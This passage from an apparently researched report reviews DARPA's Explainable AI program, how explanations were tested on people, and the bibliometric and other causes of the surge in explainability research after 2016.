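In the BAA, DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was often the most accurate method and the hardest to explain, while decision trees were easy to follow but less accurate. DARPA's best-known illustration of this plots the main machine learning methods along a downward slope, with accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. DARPA intended the program to develop new methods that would do better on both, and to give future developers a range of methods to choose from.

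The slope was not based on measurements. Gunning's slides label the explainability axis "notional", and Gunning and Aha use the same word for the whole graph. To plot real data, DARPA would have needed a way to measure how explainable a method is, and in the BAA it described measuring the effectiveness of explanations as a research challenge in its own right. The graph reflected what many researchers believed at the time. It also made the program easy to justify, because it showed a trade-off between two things the military wanted, which gave DARPA a clear problem to solve.

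By 2021 the managers had partly changed their minds. Gunning and colleagues report evidence from the program that explainability can improve performance. They attribute this to the extra information a system gets when it is trained to justify its answers. For example, a network that has to label a bird and point to the red spot on its crown is less likely to rely on the background.

This is enough to reject the idea that explanation always reduces accuracy, but not to show that there is usually no loss. The managers say that researchers still need to find out when explainable methods do better. The result also applies mainly to systems that learn to explain during training. A method such as LIME cannot affect the original model's accuracy, because it leaves that model unchanged. Its explanations may misrepresent the model, however, since a simple formula can match a complicated model only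 roughly.

### How DARPA assembled a community

DARPA required each team that built a system to include a machine learning group and a human-computer interaction group, each with its own lead researcher. DARPA argued in the BAA that breakthroughs were more likely if the two groups jointly developed the model and the way of presenting it. At Oregon State University, for example, Alan Fern and other machine learning researchers worked with Margaret Burnett, who studied how people use software. Their team watched how people followed and explained the moves of AI players in strategy games, and used what it learned to design its display.

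This requirement is probably the best evidence that DARPA caused research that would not otherwise have happened in the same form. Gunning and colleagues say that the most effective teams combined disciplines, and that researchers often have to be pushed to work outside their own field. They are judging their own policy, but it is plausible that few machine learning laboratories would have hired psychologists in 2017 without a contract that required it.

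Many of the researchers had already worked on the subject. The BAA cited 12 publications as examples of promising work on models and displays. By November 2017, at least five of these publications had an author on a funded team, and those authors included Burnett, Trevor Darrell of Berkeley and Song-Chun Zhu of the University of California, Los Angeles. DARPA had surveyed the researchers, described their work as the beginnings of a subject, and then paid several of them to continue. These researchers now had partners from another discipline and had to test their explanations on people, so the program did more than relabel their existing work. The eleven teams drew on about 30 universities, companies and other institutions in five countries.

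The psychology team, which included Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and William Clancey, surveyed earlier research on explanation for the other teams. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) expanded the survey with nearly 200 more references and made it available to researchers outside the program. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists papers that team members kept publishing until 2023, two years after the program ended.

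People from the program also helped start a workshop series. The first workshop with XAI in its title at IJCAI, a major AI conference, took place in Melbourne in August 2017, three months after work on the program began. The talks included Darrell's *Deep Learning for Perception, Action, and Explanation*. *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper submitted to the workshop, gives a web address for it that belonged to David Aha, who led the program's evaluation at the Naval Research Laboratory. The paper used the workshop's reading list to argue that the field was paying too little attention to the social sciences.

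The organizers' names are clearer for later years. Magazzeni (2018), in *IJCAI Workshop on Explainable AI (XAI-18)*, lists four organizers. Aha and Darrell came from the DARPA program, and the other two were Patrick Doherty of Linköping University and Daniele Magazzeni of King's College London. Aha and Magazzeni were organizers again the next year, according to IJCAI's *CFP* (2019), along with Rosina Weber of Drexel University and Tim Miller of the University of Melbourne, who was the main contact. The series continues in 2026 as the IJCAI-ECAI Workshop on XAI, with five organizers at institutions in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, none of whom organized the 2018 or 2019 events. People with ties to the program helped to set up the workshop, and others kept it going after the program's funding ended.

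Researchers who preferred the term "interpretability" had a venue of their own, independent of the DARPA program. They met in Sydney earlier in August 2017, and the four editors of the *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017) came from outside the DARPA teams. In 2018 the organizers of this workshop and the XAI workshop coordinated their events with two others. According to its call, the XAI workshop would concentrate on explanations from AI agents that work with people, which was close to DARPA's definition.

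The name spread outside the research groups almost at once. On August 18, 2016, eight days after the announcement, McGill University's *A new research trend?* (2016) reported that DARPA wanted to fund XAI. Gunning's update of November 2017 collected 14 press articles from that year under the heading "XAI In the News". One, from May 2017, reported that Oracle was quietly researching "Explainable AI". Oracle was not on any of DARPA's teams, so at least one large company outside the program was associated with the name before those teams had produced results.

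### What did not work

The clearest failure was the computational model of explanation. DARPA had asked the psychology team to summarize existing theories and turn them into a computer model that could predict how well a given explanation would work. The team was to deliver the model after two years and check its predictions against the other teams' results. By 2019 the published schedule listed a "theoretical model" instead, and the 2021 editorial calls the computational model "a bridge too far". The team produced diagrams and descriptions of how explanation works, which the evaluators used in designing their tests.

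A working model might have let XAI developers change an explanation and see at once whether it was likely to help a user, much as speech researchers could run a scoring program every hour. Without one, the program's researchers had to recruit people for experiments to find out, and they eventually studied about 12,700 participants.

DARPA also gave up the common test problems. Gunning had asked proposers to suggest problems that might grow into an open, international competition, and the candidates in 2017 included strategy games, driving and answering questions about images. The managers then decided it would be more valuable to let the teams explore a variety of problems. This was reasonable, since a video analyst and a drone operator need different explanations. But it meant that DARPA could not rank the teams' methods against each other, and that unfunded laboratories had no official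 XAI test to enter. The speech and text evaluations had attracted many outside groups by offering such tests.

In the BAA, DARPA asked for an open architecture in which developers could add, remove and swap parts from different teams. The program's software only partly met this aim. At the end of the program, DARPA put code, papers, reports and lessons on a public website, the XAI Toolkit. Anyone can use it, but it is a collection of separate products rather than a single system with interchangeable parts.

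The program also did not find a single method that suits everyone. The managers point out that a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They thought AI systems in 2021 were still far from being able to adjust their explanations in this way. They also noted the Berkeley team's finding that users trusted a system more if it could take their advice than if it only gave explanations. For some users, then, being able to correct a system's mistakes, which DARPA had listed as extra credit, may matter more than getting an explanation.

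### The managers' verdict

In their editorial, Gunning and colleagues conclude that the program "certainly acted as a catalyst" for XAI research, among its own teams and elsewhere. *Explainable AI*, a topic page from the engineering society IEEE, similarly dates the field's current shape to the years after 2016 and mentions the program first. Neither source compares this growth with what would have happened without DARPA. Two of the four people who wrote the editorial had managed the program, one had led its evaluation team and the fourth had given DARPA technical support.

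In 2017, Carnegie Mellon's team set out to create a new scientific discipline just for explaining systems that learn by trial and error. By 2021, XAI was a well-known name with its own workshops, but the program's leaders were still cautious about whether they had created a field. They wrote that perhaps "in the future" a research discipline specific to XAI would form where computer science, psychology and other subjects meet.

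The editorial also shows that the program's safety concern was people relying on a system at the wrong moment. According to the editorial, the press in 2015 was full of speculation about superintelligence and an "AI apocalypse", but by 2021 this had "faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity". DARPA's measures covered users' satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust, but not whether an explanation would expose a model that someone had deliberately tampered with. One tool came close to addressing that problem by helping people inspect training data that an attacker had poisoned. Its developers applied it to a dataset from IARPA's TrojAI program.

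## How explanations are tested, inside the program and outside it

Software can score a speech recognizer's transcript, but an explanation is harder to score because its purpose is to change what a person understands and does. DARPA therefore planned to test explanations on people, and Gunning's slides for the 2016 Proposers Day listed five things to measure.

### The five measures

User satisfaction is the easiest of the five to measure. After working with a system, an analyst rates how clear and how useful its explanations were. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, who were part of the program's psychology team, present a questionnaire for this in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting which of nine draft statements belonged in it. Eight students and junior researchers then used it to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good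 ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30. The team concluded that the questionnaire was valid, but the evidence is weak. The sample was tiny, the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the bad explanations were sparse and partly false. The test therefore didn't show how people would rate an explanation that is clear and detailed but wrong, which a real system may give them.

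A user's mental model is their own understanding of how the system works. To test it, an evaluator could show a drone operator a new situation and ask what the drone will do next and why. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one such test, because different tests can give conflicting results. They cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding it.

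Task performance measures whether explanations lead to better decisions. An analyst might sort items the system has flagged into real finds and false alarms, first with explanations and then without them, so the evaluator can compare the mistakes.

An evaluator could test for appropriate trust by giving the operator a list of future missions and asking which ones to leave to the drone. The operator should exclude the missions the drone would probably fail. Hoffman and colleagues advise asking about trust repeatedly during an experiment, since one bizarre mistake can make a user reject all of the system's output, including what is correct.

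The last measure is the ability to correct errors, which starts with finding them. A team at Oregon State University later tested that first step. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes how people who knew strategy games but not AI went through an AI player's decisions and looked for flaws in its reasoning.

None of this settles how good a result has to be. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a 90% success rate would be worrying for a surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome but miraculous for one who operates on spines. They write that such thresholds "come from policy", and Gunning's list of measures did not include any.

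### From a shared test to separate studies

The original plan had the teams work on shared problems in the second phase, much like the common task method of the speech programs. The Naval Research Laboratory would define the problems with the teams, then measure how well each system did its job and how much its explanations helped. It would also test existing machine learning methods to give the teams a baseline to beat.

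After the managers dropped the common problems, each team ran experiments on a problem of its own. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, reported that the developers were assessing how much their own systems improved users' understanding, trust and performance. The psychology team had helped the evaluator define a framework for these tests, but the developers ran the tests themselves.

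This made the quality of the experiments a concern, and for the program's final year Eric Vorm's team at the Naval Research Laboratory developed an "explanation scoring system" that scored the design of a user study rather than the explanation itself. The evaluators looked at the task, the choice of users, the hypothesis, data collection and analysis, and several other elements. A careful experiment that found an explanation useless could therefore score higher than a sloppy one with impressive results. The system was a sensible check on teams that were evaluating their own work, but it could not show whose explanations were best.

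According to the managers' 2021 editorial, the program held three major evaluations, and about 12,700 people took part in its user studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through the experiments alone, many on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. A local ethics board and a Defense Department office had to review every study plan.

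### Four kinds of explanation at Oregon State

A supervised experiment could take a lot of work to produce a single result. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes one that tested which explanations help people who are not AI experts understand an AI game player.

The researchers built a simple strategy game so that everyone would see the same decisions. The AI controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants, which contain objects such as forts and towns, some friendly and some hostile. Each turn, it must attack one quadrant. It gains points for harming enemies and loses points when it or its friends are harmed. In 30,000 practice games, it had learned to estimate how many points each attack would eventually bring.

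The researchers divided 124 people into four groups:

- One group saw only the AI's moves and the score.
- Another also saw saliency maps, which use brightness to show what the AI's estimates depended on most. To make them, a program changed one property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and recorded how much the estimate moved.
- A third group saw reward bars, which split each estimate into six types of reward.
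- The last group saw both the maps and the bars.

The reward bars rely on a simple sum:

estimated value of an attack = total of the estimates for the six types of reward

As an invented example, suppose the AI values an attack at 90 points. The bars might show +70 for damaging an enemy fort, +50 for destroying it and −30 for later damage to a friendly fort. A participant can then see that the AI predicts some harm to its own side but gives more weight to the gains.

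None of the participants was majoring in computer science or had taken a course in AI. In a two-hour session, each went through 14 of the AI's decisions. They predicted which object it would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation, so the predictions tested what they had learned from earlier explanations. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the AI made decisions. The researchers scored these against a list of four basic ideas, worth 25% each, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors.

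People who saw both the maps and the bars wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.005). If the explanations made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance in about one in 200 such experiments. People who saw only the maps or only the bars did not do significantly better than people who saw no explanation.

The predictions did not show the same benefit. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Some people had tried to weigh everything they had seen, when a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy" would have given the right answer. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. No group did better than guessing at the most counter-intuitive decisions, and none showed signs of improving with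 practice.

The most interesting result for safety came from only eight people, who noticed that the AI predicted penalties for hurting its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had picked up this "paranoia" in training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random to explore. The flaw was hard to see in the AI's play because the trained AI appeared to attack friends only when it had no other option. All eight had seen the reward bars, but most people who saw the bars missed the flaw. Users may therefore not find a flaw even when an explanation contains evidence of it.

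The game was simple and the participants had only 14 decisions to learn from, so the results may not carry over to a real military system. But they show why one measure is not enough. People given more explanation wrote better descriptions but sometimes made worse predictions. Dodge and colleagues later said the comparison had no clear winner. The team then adapted the Army's after-action review, a set sequence of questions about what should have happened, what did happen and why. In a later experiment with a different game, people who followed this procedure found more of the AI's flaws and raised fewer false alarms than people who had the same explanations without it.

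### Tests without people

Researchers can also test explanations automatically. For example, a program can delete the words that an explanation marks as important and measure how much the model's output changes. If it hardly changes, the explanation probably marked the wrong words. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a popular classification that separates such automatic tests from two kinds of test with people. One usually gives lay people a simplified task, and the other gives the intended users their real task.

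Automatic tests take few resources and are easy to repeat, so they suit rankings. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) uses them to rank many explanation methods, but the scores often conflict. In one of its comparisons, LIME comes fourth on one measure of robustness and seventeenth on three others. Rong and colleagues add that a good automatic score does not guarantee that people will prefer the explanation.

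People are poor judges of whether an explanation is true to the model. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024) point out in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* that a user can find an explanation understandable and trustworthy even though it misrepresents what the model does. Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations tended to make people feel they understood a model better, but tests of that understanding had mixed results. A method therefore needs to pass both an automatic check of its accuracy and a test with people.

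### How many papers test with people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest estimate of how many papers in the field test their methods on people. The team searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They narrowed these to 253 by searching for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", then read them. Sixteen were off topic, and 128 of the rest had tested their method on people, which is 0.7% of the original total.

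This figure is a minimum and probably far too low. The narrower search required a word such as "human" or "user" next to one from a short list that included "experiment", "test" and "interview". The list did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" or "124 participants" would not qualify. Even the broader search would have missed the Oregon State experiment, since its title and abstract contain neither "XAI" nor "explainable AI". Suh and colleagues argue that even if they had missed nine out of ten tests, the share would be only 7%.

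Other researchers have found higher shares of papers with user tests in smaller samples that they read more closely. Suh and colleagues cite a review by Nauta and others of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. In another review, of 25 papers on explaining systems that learn by trial and error, eight had user tests. One in five is the more believable figure for leading conferences, but nobody has a reliable figure for the whole literature. In all of these counts, most papers offer an explanation method without checking whether it helps anyone.

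Some of the tests are also weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many tested little more than whether participants found the method explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones.

The number of user studies has grown since the program, but so has the number of papers on explainable AI. Kim and colleagues found 73 papers that compared explanations in user studies and met their other criteria, 68 of them from 2021 or later. But their share of all the papers the search returned fell from about 7% in 2021 to about 4% in 2023. These percentages are only a rough guide because the review left out image data and robots or other agents that explain their own actions, which were central to DARPA's program.

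The papers that did test with people rarely used the same tests. Only 19 of the 73 used an evaluation framework, such as a published questionnaire, that another paper in the sample also used. Some of the shared questionnaires came from outside the field, including one that psychologists and business researchers use to study trust in online sellers. Four papers used the satisfaction scale from DARPA's psychology team, but according to Kim and colleagues, none is known to have used it in its original form, which they describe as having nine items and three possible answers. That may be slightly unfair, because Hoffman and colleagues used that version to ask researchers which items to keep, and then set aside one confusing item in their analysis. Two of the four papers used eight items, so they may have been following the finished scale.

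The results of these studies are hard to combine because the tests differ. Some studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed found that explanations helped, some found no benefit, and others found a benefit only for certain users or measures. If two studies disagree about trust, for instance, the cause could be the users, the task or the questions the researchers asked.

### A standard ignored, or nothing to adopt

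This record can be read as showing that DARPA set a good standard and the field ignored it, since the program's list of measures was public from 2016 and its questionnaires from 2018, and any laboratory could have used them. Some of the program's ideas did spread, however. *Explanation User Interfaces*, a review of 146 papers by Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), credits DARPA with the idea of an interface between the explanation method and the user. Rong and colleagues sorted their 97 user studies under trust, understanding, usability and performance, which is close to Gunning's list. But psychologists had measured most of these things long before 2016, so the resemblance is weak evidence of DARPA's influence.

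The evidence better fits the other reading, that the program gave outsiders nothing definite to adopt. DARPA published advice on how to measure explanations, but no shared problem, test set or table of results. A laboratory that followed the advice still had to design its own experiment and could not compare its result with anyone else's. Cappuccio and colleagues find that there is still no agreed definition of a good explanation, and that most work relies on the researchers' own intuition.

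Even with a common task, every new entry would have needed new participants, and students, analysts and drone operators might have ranked the same explanations differently. Many machine learning researchers would probably still have chosen automatic tests because they are faster.

DARPA could still have offered more than it did. Hoffman and colleagues suggested comparing systems by how many practice cases a user needs to perform well enough, which might have put them on "a level playing field". Oregon State published its game, code and study materials. A game like that, with a fixed set of decisions and an official tester, could have let outside laboratories submit their own explanations for testing.

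## What caused the surge in explainability research after 2016

Many laboratories outside DARPA's program started publishing on explainable AI, though few adopted the program's way of testing explanations. The growth began around the time of DARPA's announcement in August 2016, but other developments in those years could also explain it. Organizations put neural networks that nobody could interpret into practical use, the European Union adopted a new data protection law, researchers released free software for explaining models, and reporters found signs that algorithms were treating people unfairly.

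### How much the literature grew

The publication count most relevant to DARPA comes from Berkouk and colleagues at CNIL, the French data protection authority. They collected more than 16,000 papers from Semantic Scholar, a free research index, and place a turning point around 2015 and 2016. Use of "explainable AI" and related terms grew suddenly from 2016 and gradually displaced the older vocabulary of "interpretability". *The field of explainable AI* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2024), an earlier summary based on about 12,000 papers, describes a "sudden appearance" of publications after DARPA's program.

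*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) covers 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022. Computer science papers dominate the collection, and their number grew fairly steadily. The number of papers in other subjects, such as medicine, had its biggest jumps in 2016, 2018 and 2021.

Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, found very few papers before 2018 and a steep rise after 2020. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, counted 405 papers on transparency and explainability at six AI conferences in 2025. That was 14% more than the 355 in 2024, which was down from 393 in 2023.

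| Count | Where they looked | What they looked for | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Scopus, about ten years, without reviews | "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable", "understandable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning" | 18,254 |
| Berkouk and colleagues | Semantic Scholar | publications on explainable AI | over 16,000 |
| Jacovi | Semantic Scholar, to 2022 | at least two of 20 terms, including "interpretability", "saliency" and "feature importance", plus papers from reading lists and citations | 5,199 |
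| Shrinivasa and colleagues | OpenAlex, from 2016 | "explainable AI", "XAI", "explainability" or "interpretable machine learning" | 1,521 after cleaning |
| Stanford HAI | six conferences, 2025 only | keywords for transparency and explainability | 405 |

The largest total is twelve times the smallest multi-year one, so none of them can serve as the size of the field.

### How keywords change the curve

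In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched the Web of Science index for exact phrases. "Explainable artificial intelligence" appeared in one paper a year from 2004 to 2006, in none from 2007 to 2016, and then in two in 2017, 22 in 2018 and 1,963 in 2024. On these counts alone, the field seems to have appeared from almost nothing just after DARPA's announcement.

Use of the term "interpretable machine learning" followed a different pattern, rising from 4 papers in 2014 to 960 in 2024. By this measure, a small subject already existed and then grew rapidly. The older terms were still more common in 2018, when 33 papers used either "interpretable machine learning" or "interpretable artificial intelligence".

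How "explainable" compares with "interpretable" in popularity depends on the noun that follows. In 2024, "explainable artificial intelligence" was about 30 times as common as "interpretable artificial intelligence", which only 64 papers used, but only twice as common as "interpretable machine learning". With "machine learning", the two adjectives may be about equally common. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) gives Scopus figures for 2025 of 8,097 papers for one phrase and 7,767 for the other, although its text is inconsistent about which one leads.

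Use of the older phrase, "interpretable machine learning," rose 240-fold in ten years. It should have declined if researchers had only switched to DARPA's name, so something was bringing in new work under both names.

Part of the increase reflects the growth of AI research as a whole. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that growth sped up after 2015 in all five of the subfields it covers. But papers on interpretable machine learning rose from 4 to 960, and a tenfold rise would have produced only 40, so explainability research grew much faster than AI research overall.

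Explainability research may no longer be growing faster than AI research as a whole at the leading conferences. According to Stanford HAI, papers on responsible AI, a category that includes explainability, have made up about 8% of the total at the large general conferences since 2019. Between 2023 and 2024, HAI's count of conference papers on transparency and explainability fell by a tenth, while the number of Web of Science papers using DARPA's phrase "explainable AI" rose by 54%. Most of the recent growth therefore seems to come from outside these conferences, probably from people who apply explanation methods in medicine, engineering and other subjects.

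### The DARPA program

DARPA arguably helped cause the surge by giving a scattered subject a name, a definition and a deadline at the same time. In the autumn of 2016, dozens of groups had a reason to describe their work as explainable AI, whether or not they later got a contract, and the press repeated the name.

The DARPA program began too late to explain the whole surge. Berkouk and colleagues say that the change of vocabulary largely coincided with the program's launch, which they date to 2015. But according to Gunning and colleagues, DARPA only formulated the program that year, and funded work did not start until May 2017. One early product, the psychology team's review of earlier research, is dated February 2018, according to the preface of *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*. The program's output therefore accounts for none of the growth in 2016 and very little of the growth in 2017.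 The announcement could have affected papers finished in the last months of 2016, but a jump in medical papers that year must have had other causes, since most of those papers were probably complete by August.

The program was also too small to account directly for the number of papers. Even if each of its twelve research teams had published 20 papers a year for four years, a generous estimate, they would have produced 960, or about 6% of the French collection. The number of papers also kept rising after the funding ended in 2021. In Web of Science, the number using DARPA's phrase doubled between 2022 and 2024.

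Any larger effect must have been indirect, through outsiders who read the program's work or adopted its framing. Citations are one way to look for such an effect. Jacovi lists the ten computer science papers most cited by other computer science papers on explainability. LIME comes first, and SHAP, a later tool of the same type, comes second. Most of the others describe ways to show which parts of an input a neural network relied on. Four of the ten were public before DARPA's announcement. All ten were public by the end of June 2017, less than two months after the contracts began, so the program cannot have produced them.

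The dates in the list from Shrinivasa and colleagues fit better with the idea that DARPA caused the surge, because eight of its ten most cited papers appeared in 2018 or later. However, none of the ten has a leader of a DARPA team as its first author, and at least four are surveys of other people's research. In the second most cited, Cynthia Rudin argues for making important decisions with models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones.

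Counting how many of these papers acknowledge funding from the program would be a more direct check, but the bibliometric studies do not report this and Jacovi's data set has no field for funders. The names and dates make it unlikely that the program was the main source of the widely cited papers, but they cannot rule out that DARPA paid for part of the later work, since a paper can have several sponsors.

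### Opaque models in everyday use

Deep learning began to outperform other methods around 2012, and within a few years hospitals, armies and public agencies were considering systems whose reasoning nobody could follow. People responsible for the results wanted explanations, and would have wanted them even without DARPA. This demand arose in every country and discipline that adopted the technology, which can explain why the older phrase became more common along with the newer one, and why medicine became the second most productive discipline in the French collection.

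This explanation also fits the earliest dates. Three of the ten papers at the top of Jacovi's list appeared between 2013 and 2015, and all three are about networks that recognize images, the task where deep learning had its first big success. DARPA's managers gave the same reason for starting their program, so if the explanation is right, the program was itself a result of the trend.

The gap of about four years between the breakthrough and the surge does not seriously weaken the argument, because researchers had little reason to explain a network while it was only competing in image recognition contests. Explanations became necessary when people proposed to act on the network's output.

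The spread of deep learning explains why people worried about black boxes around 2016, but not why so many of them settled on producing explanations after the fact. They could have relied on thorough testing, as engineers do with many things they cannot explain. Organizations could also have refused to use opaque models for important decisions, as Rudin recommends.

### European data protection law

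The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in April 2016 and has applied since May 2018, gives a reason to explain automated decisions. It restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, and entitles the people affected to meaningful information about the logic involved. A non-binding passage in its preamble goes further and mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Lawyers have since argued about whether the regulation creates a "right to explanation" and, if so, whether that right covers individual decisions or only the system in general.

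A bank with an opaque credit model may have reason to prepare for even an uncertain legal duty to explain its decisions, because fines under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The law also applies to foreign companies that serve people in Europe. Berkouk and colleagues found that influential papers were citing the regulation as a major motive for explainability research by 2017. It took effect in 2018, one of the three years in which Jacovi found rapid growth in explainability research outside computer science.

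The field's most cited works include legal writing, though Semantic Scholar files some of it under other subjects. It lists an early paper on the "right to explanation" under mathematics, where the paper is close to the top of Jacovi's list. A later one, *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, is filed under economics and receives over half of the citations that explainability papers in economics get from other subjects. Papers filed under law have had little influence on computer scientists. The percentages in Jacovi's table imply that computer science papers in the collection cite them only about 54 times, and 24 of those citations are to a single article, *Accountable Algorithms*.

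Citing a law in a paper's introduction takes little effort and doesn't show that the law caused the research. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners what they had wanted from explanations in a recent project. Twenty named trust, 20 named understanding patterns in data, 18 named finding faults in a model, and only three named compliance with regulations. The sample is small and self-selected, and a bank's legal department might have answered differently. In a much larger survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 60% of organizations said in 2025 that the GDPR influenced their responsible AI practices. But those practices include privacy, the GDPR's main subject, so the figure is weak evidence of the law's influence on work on explanations.

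The location of researchers also suggests that the law was not the main cause. In 2025, authors in China contributed to 812 of the responsible AI papers at the six conferences Stanford HAI tracks, compared with 394 for authors in the United States and 68 for those in Germany, the leading EU country. The law probably made explainability more attractive to companies and grant committees, especially from 2018, but most of the growth took place where the law was a distant concern at most.

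### Free tools

Many people who wanted an explanation could download a method instead of inventing one. LIME had been available since early 2016. In May 2017, the month DARPA's funded work began, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington made SHAP public. Like LIME, SHAP gives each input a number for how much that input contributed to an output, but it derives the numbers from the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint profit among partners.

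To see how the rule works, suppose a model uses an applicant's income and savings to estimate the chance that they will repay a loan.

- With neither fact, the estimate is 0.2, the average for all applicants.
- With only the applicant's income, it is 0.5.
- With only the savings, it is 0.3.
- With both, it is 0.8.

How much of the rise from 0.2 to 0.8 belongs to income depends on the order in which the model learns the facts. If income comes first, it adds 0.3. If it comes after savings, it adds 0.5. The Shapley value is the average over all the possible orders:

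contribution of income = (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.4

contribution of savings = (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2

The contributions always add up to the full difference, in this case 0.6. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so SHAP often estimates the average. To get a prediction "without" a fact, SHAP usually replaces it with values from other applicants, and the result can mislead if the combinations are unrealistic.

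Someone with a trained model and a little programming experience could apply either tool in an afternoon. A hospital team that had built a model to predict kidney failure, for example, could include a chart of the model's most important inputs in its paper. This ease of use is a good explanation for growth outside computer science, and the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues supports it. About 71% of their respondents had used methods of this type. Asked why they chose a method, 53% said it was easy to use or well documented and 47% said it was popular, while only 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it.

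The citations support the same conclusion, with LIME and SHAP in the top two places on Jacovi's list. A paper that adapts SHAP to decision trees is also among the computer science papers on explainability that other disciplines cite most. SHAP is missing from the top ten of Shrinivasa and colleagues, probably because of their keywords again. The original paper's title includes the phrase "interpreting model predictions" but none of their search terms.

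The tools cannot explain how the surge began, though. LIME was only months old when growth picked up in 2016, and its developers wrote it because people already distrusted opaque models. More likely, the tools increased an existing interest by making papers on explainability much easier to produce. DARPA deserves little credit for that, because both tools came from outside its program.

### Worry about fairness

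In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported on software that US courts used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, the software labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer kept the formula secret, so defendants could not find out how the software calculated their scores. Many readers came to treat explanation and fairness as a single demand. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, soon issued a statement encouraging institutions to explain the decisions they made with algorithms.

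The dispute over ProPublica's article fits the timing of the surge as well as DARPA's program does, and its influence shows in the citations. A reply to the article is among the psychology papers that computer scientists working on explainability cite most. Several of the law papers on Jacovi's lists are about predictive policing or discrimination.

Worry about fairness probably made the public more receptive to explainable AI, but much of the research it inspired was on fairness itself. Explanation is not the obvious remedy for unfairness. ProPublica found the disparity by comparing the software's scores with what the defendants later did, without seeing inside the software. Researchers who worried mainly about fairness built a separate field, with its own name and conferences. Stanford HAI counted 462 papers on fairness and bias in 2025, more than on transparency and explainability.

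### Old work under a new name

Some of the surge may be research that would have appeared anyway under another label. Work on explainability dates back to the expert systems of the 1970s, and *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) says that people seemed to be rediscovering the subject.

The most specific evidence concerns fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with statements that can be partly true. A fuzzy controller might follow the rule "if the room is fairly warm, turn the heating down a little". People can read such rules, and since about 1999 fuzzy logic researchers had studied how to keep them readable as systems grew. In 2018, *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* reported that about a third of contributions to explainable AI came from the fuzzy logic community.

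The figure depends on what the study counted as XAI. In October 2017 its authors searched Scopus for titles and keywords containing forms of "interpretable", "comprehensible", "understandable", "explainable" or "self-explanatory". They kept 3,737 papers from 2000 onward in computer science, mathematics and engineering. Of these, 1,054 (28%) also mentioned fuzzy methods. The results also included work on the quality of aerial photographs and on a branch of mathematical logic, because both use the word "interpretability". The most common keyword researchers gave their papers was "interpretability", not "explainability".

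The study itself applied the XAI label to nearly two decades of fuzzy logic publications, so it does not show that fuzzy logic researchers renamed their projects to follow DARPA's money or fashion. It does show that a large body of work was available for relabelling before the program had produced anything, and that an account of XAI written in 2018 could absorb it all at once.

Francisco Herrera, the most cited author in that study, later co-wrote the 2020 survey of explainable AI that tops the list of Shrinivasa and colleagues. That survey covers far more than fuzzy systems, so in his case the new name seems to have come with broader interests, though one career cannot show whether the same was true of the rest of the community.

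The same study shows why citation counts can't reliably separate the causes. Its introduction justifies the subject by citing the Association for Computing Machinery's statement, the GDPR and DARPA's program, all within a few paragraphs. When authors cite all the reasons together, counting mentions doesn't show which one motivated them.

### Explainability as a shield

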